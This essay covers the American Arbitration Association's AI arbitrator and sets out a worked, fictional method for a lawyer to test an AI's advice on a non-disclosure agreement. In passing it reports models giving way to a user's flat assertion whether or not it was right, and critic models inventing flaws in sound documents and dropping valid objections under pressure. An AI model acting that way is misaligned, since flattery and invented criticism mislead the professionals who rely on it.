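Courts usually encounter AI reasoning without planning to, but the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that resolves disputes outside court, has made it part of its procedure. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

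American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service's web page, describes the steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI produces further summaries of the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, with a timeline. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
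3. The AI analyses the key issues. The human arbitrator reviews this analysis and can give the AI feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award. The human arbitrator revises it as needed, then signs and issues it.

The parties see everything in the first two steps and the final award, but not the analysis of the key issues or the draft award.

This gives the parties a good opportunity to correct facts. If PAJ's dispute had gone through such a system and its summary had omitted the agreed fact that the delay did no harm, PAJ could have restored it before anyone applied the law. Freiesleben and colleagues count a wrong input among the strongest grounds for contesting a decision, and the AAA lets the parties check for wrong inputs before a decision is made.

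The parties have no such opportunity with the legal reasoning. If the AI chose *Cutaia* over *Hernandez*, PAJ could not object before the award and would depend on the human arbitrator to notice. The AAA makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, 2025). The AI's draft cites the case record, which should make its factual claims easier to check. But the arbitrator starts from a finished argument for one result, and experiments with other readers suggest that a fluent explanation can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

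The AAA reports that the system resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. In its description of the service, it does not report how often arbitrators change the AI's draft or reject its conclusion. Those figures would help show whether the human review is more than a formality, although a low rate of changes could also mean the drafts are good.

When a human signs the award, somebody is accountable for it, but the losing party can't tell from the signature which parts of the reasoning came from the AI. That party usually can't appeal on the law either, because under the Federal Arbitration Act, US courts set awards aside on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, which do not include ordinary legal mistakes. By the time the parties first see the legal reasoning, it is therefore nearly too late to challenge it.

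## How a professional can question an AI's legal conclusion

A lawyer who gets advice from an AI system can test its legal reasoning before anyone acts on it, unlike the parties to an AI-assisted arbitration. The lawyer only needs to be able to run the model again, not to have access to its internal activity. The steps in this test come from separate lines of research, so it is uncertain how well they work together.

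Suppose that Arden, a manufacturer, has received a pricing study from a supplier called Corran under a non-disclosure agreement. Arden wants to pass the study to Brook, an affiliated company with the same parent. Brook would use it to negotiate its own prices with Corran. (The agreement and the model outputs in this example are fictional.) Two clauses matter:

- Clause 4: "The Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any third party without the Discloser's written consent."
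- Clause 5: "The Recipient shall use Confidential Information, and allow others to use it, only to evaluate Arden's proposed supply contract."

The AI advises that Arden may not share the study without Corran's consent, because Brook is a separate company and therefore a third party under clause 4.

### Record the question and split the answer

The lawyer first records the model, its version, the date, the settings, the exact prompt, the documents supplied and the full output. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a different answer came from a changed clause or a changed model. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) similarly recommends recording the tool, the date, the task, the output and the steps the lawyer took to verify it. But a lawyer could describe the task as "asked about clause 4", which isn't enough to rerun the question. The Bar Standards Board's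 *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), for barristers in England and Wales, also suggests keeping prompt histories, and audit logs that show how a barrister generated the outputs they rely on.

The question is about the agreement, so the lawyer should leave the pricing study out of the prompt. Uploading it might breach clause 4, since the AI provider could also count as a third party. The Bar Standards Board quotes a 2026 decision in which a UK tribunal said uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. Alabama's guidance recommends using closed business systems and substitute names.

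Next, the lawyer splits the answer into its parts, with an extra row for the facts, which IRAC leaves out.

| Part | What the AI wrote | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Brook and Arden have the same parent | Whether the AI considered what Brook wants the study for |
| Issue | Is Brook a third party? | Whether another clause raises a separate issue |
| Rule | Clause 4 | The exact wording, the definitions and any amendments |
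| Application | Brook is a separate company, so it is a third party | The unstated premise that every company outside the agreement is a third party |
| Conclusion | Arden needs Corran's written consent | Whether consent to disclosure would be enough |

### Read each source

The AI has quoted clause 4 correctly, but the lawyer has to read the rest of the agreement to know what the clause means. Suppose the agreement does not define "third party", and clause 11 allows either side to transfer the agreement to "an Affiliate". This supports the AI's reading, because the drafters apparently named affiliates when they wanted to include them. The AI did not make this argument, and a lawyer who checked only clause 4 would have missed it.

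If the AI also cites a case, the lawyer should read the cited passage. A decision that two companies in a group are separate legal persons may be real and current, but it does not establish what "third party" means in a contract unless the court interpreted similar words.

A careful reader may notice clause 5 at this stage. Brook wants the study for its own negotiations, and clause 5 forbids that use even if clause 4 allows the disclosure. A lawyer who misses clause 5 here has another chance to find it in the later steps.

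### Ask the same question ten times

The lawyer now runs the identical prompt in ten new sessions, with any memory feature switched off. Suppose that eight answers say Arden may not share the study and two say it may. A standard way to estimate the model's true rate from so few runs is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

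With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. The model might give this answer nearly every time or only about half the time. Even if all ten answers matched, the true rate could be as low as 72%. With 40 matching answers out of 50, the range narrows to 67% to 89%.

Repeating a question therefore gives a rough measure of how stable a model's answer is, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct. In the experiment with the Nebraska and Kansas accident, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong law in every run set in Wyoming. Likewise, a model that overlooks clause 5 every time will give consistent but incomplete advice.

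The two minority answers are worth reading in full. Suppose both contain the argument that "third party" means someone outside the corporate group. Arden would make the same argument if Corran complained, and nothing in the first answer suggested it.

### Change the clause, then an irrelevant detail

If the AI based its advice on clause 4, changing the clause's decisive words should change the answer. The lawyer replaces "any third party" with "any third party other than an Affiliate of the Recipient" and asks the question ten more times. Suppose the answer is still no seven times.

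It would be easy to conclude that the model ignored the clause. But six of the seven answers now rely on clause 5, so the first answer had left out a second sufficient ground, as in Arunkumar's housing example. To test both grounds, the lawyer has to vary them together. If the AI is right about what "third party" means, the correct answers to "may Arden share the study?" are:

| | Brook negotiates its own prices | Brook helps Arden evaluate the supply contract |
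|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 as written | No | No |
| Clause 4 with affiliates exempt | No | Yes |

Suppose only one of the ten answers in the bottom right version is no, compared with eight in the original. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller drops are harder to interpret. If the change made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between eight and three would still appear about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

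The lawyer then changes something that should not matter, such as who is asking. The original prompt came from Arden's lawyer, and the new one comes from Corran's. The question in both should be whether the agreement permits the disclosure, not what the client should do, because good advice may be more cautious for one client than for another.

Even if all ten answers are now no, the lawyer can't yet conclude that the model favours whoever asks, because a difference between ten and eight would arise by chance almost half the time. The lawyer would need more runs or a much larger difference.

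### Put the other side's case and look for the fact that would reverse the advice

The lawyer could reply to the AI, "I think affiliates aren't third parties." In the tests of questioning, however, many models gave way to a flat assertion whether or not it was right. A better method is to open a new session and present both readings without saying who holds them:

- A third party is anyone who has not signed the agreement.
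- A third party is anyone outside the Recipient's corporate group.

The lawyer asks the model which reading the agreement supports better and which words support it. The lawyer reverses the order of the readings in half the runs, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first or last. The main benefit is a well-argued case for each reading, which the lawyer can check against the agreement. A count of how often the model chooses each reading is less useful, because it has no more authority than the model's first answer.

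Finally, the lawyer asks which fact would reverse the advice. Suppose the model's answer is Corran's written consent. The lawyer adds a letter in which Corran agrees that Brook may receive the study and use it in its own negotiations, and the advice should change to yes. The lawyer then replaces the letter with a phone call in which Corran's sales manager raised no objection. The advice should go back to no, because clause 4 requires written consent. If the advice is yes both times, the model has responded to the idea of consent without applying the clause.

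The reply also gives the lawyer a reason to check the client's files for such a letter. If Corran has already sent one, the original advice was wrong, and rerunning the original prompt could not have revealed why.

### A second AI as critic

Some lawyers ask an AI to criticise a draft. Guttenbeil (2026), in *Hallucinated scepticism*, complains that the tools usually invent weaknesses when given a strong document. Many of the supposed flaws are points the document already answers, and some are points the same output has just described as strengths. An invented flaw is harder to catch than an invented case because there is no case name to look up.

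This is one practitioner's experience, without a count of good and bad criticisms, and writers don't judge criticism of their own work neutrally. Still, several of Guttenbeil's remedies take little effort. A professional can state in the prompt that "no genuine weakness" is an acceptable answer, and can require the critic to quote the passage it objects to and reconcile any point that appears as both a strength and a weakness.

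Requiring the critic to quote the advice makes omissions hard to challenge. The real flaw in the advice to Arden is that it omits clause 5, so the critic has no passage to quote. The critic should therefore also be allowed to quote the agreement.

Guttenbeil's main technique is to reject the model's criticisms for three to five rounds, until it drops the invented ones and engages with the text. This is risky because the model may withdraw valid criticisms under pressure too, and a user who doesn't already know which ones are valid will see only that the model has conceded.

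*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on AI critics. A moot court is a practice hearing in which a lawyer answers questions from people playing the judges. The researchers had five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, play US Supreme Court justices in cases argued in 2024. Some versions could also search the case files, making eight simulators in all.

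The researchers tested whether the simulators would raise the same issues as the real hearings. Each simulator responded to 30 opening statements, three times as each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators raised some aspect of more than 60% of the issues, but the best one fully covered only 41%. These results combine all 27 responses to each statement, so a lawyer who asks for criticism once should expect to miss more issues.

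The researchers also planted errors in the lawyers' arguments. The best simulators challenged more than 80% of the errors for seven of the ten types, including confusion between a sufficient and a necessary condition. All of them struggled with errors about numbers and samples. Telling the simulators to pick at even minor logical flaws helped them detect errors. But when a lawyer conceded the case and began arguing for the other side, every simulator objected less than 10% of the time.

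Every argument in the planted-error test contained an error, so the test does not show how often the models would attack a sound one, which is Guttenbeil's complaint. A lawyer can check this on a small scale by giving the critic two versions of a memorandum, one verified and one with a deliberate mistake, such as a quotation of clause 4 that omits the word "written". If the critic finds equally serious flaws in both, its criticism is of little use. If it finds the mistake and accepts the sound version, its objections to the real advice deserve more attention. The lawyer still needs to check each objection against the agreement, and a lack of objections proves little, because different models can make the same mistake.

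### What professional bodies and courts ask for

Most professional guidance focuses on checking sources. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* tells lawyers to pull the primary source for every cited case, check quotations and document a supervisor's approval. Alabama's guidance adds that a second lawyer or a senior paralegal should review AI-assisted briefs before filing. It compares an AI draft to a first-year associate's work, which needs a substantive review, not just confirmation that it "looks right".

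The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that competence requires more than detecting fabricated results. It says lawyers must review the analysis as well as the citations, and reassess a tool when its provider changes the model. The Bar Standards Board warns barristers not to assume that an AI's response "has followed a particular reasoning approach" or considered all the relevant information. This warning fits the experimental evidence on whether an AI's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Neither body tells lawyers to rerun a question or alter a clause to see whether the answer changes, although California's guidance says outputs may be "probabilistic, not deterministic".

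Courts have turned some of this advice into rules. A New York rule in force since 1 June 2026 lets lawyers use AI in court papers without disclosing it but requires them to review the papers carefully (New York State Unified Court System, 2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence. Those who don't may face sanctions that end their case.

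These rules would catch an invented case, but they may not catch the mistake in Arden's advice, because its only citation is accurate and the mistake is an omission. California's duty to review the analysis does cover that omission.

Records can also help an opponent. The Alabama State Bar warns that prompts, drafts and logs may be discoverable, meaning the other side can demand them in litigation. Arden's lawyer now has two answers that support sharing the study and a well-argued case for each reading, and Corran's lawyers would want whatever supports their side. Courts have so far disagreed about whether a party's private AI records are protected. A firm should decide in advance what it keeps and for how long, because deleting logs once litigation is likely can cause worse trouble. Having no record is also dangerous, as the expert in *Weber* found when he could not say what he had asked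 Copilot.

Linna and Linna warn that AI can slow legal proceedings down if people have to double-check and correct its output, but they give no figure. The Alabama State Bar uses the example of a brief that an AI drafts in ten minutes and a lawyer would have drafted in four hours. On those numbers, checking could take up to 3 hours and 50 minutes before the AI cost more time than it saved. (The lawyer may bill for the review, but not for the four hours.)

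The full procedure for Arden takes about 80 runs: ten for the original question, 30 for the other versions in the table of clauses, and ten each for the change of asker, the two readings, the letter and the phone call. Software can submit them automatically, but a lawyer who spends a minute on the conclusion and main ground of each answer will need 80 minutes to read them. That is too long for a routine question. When time is short, the lawyer should read the whole agreement and skip the reruns, because only reading the agreement can show that the advice is right.

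### Faults the procedure can miss

These tests will not reveal an authority that the model never mentions. If a statute overrode clause 4 and the model left it out of all 80 answers, the lawyer would find it only through ordinary legal research. The Bar Standards Board warns that relying on AI without such research may breach a barrister's duty not to recklessly mislead others.

The procedure also can't detect an influence that nobody thinks to vary. The answer might depend on Brook's name, the order of the documents or the country in the letterhead. It might also depend on the software vendor's instructions, which the lawyer can't see or change. Testing 20 such details one at a time, with ten runs each, takes 200 runs. Some influences may appear only in combination, and testing every pair takes another 1,900 runs.

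A lawyer who tests the right detail can still miss its influence if that influence is weak. If a detail changes the answer in one run out of 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs will show no change. A one-in-20 risk is small for a single memorandum, but if the same detail appeared in 10,000 of an insurer's claims, it would change the result in about 500 of them.
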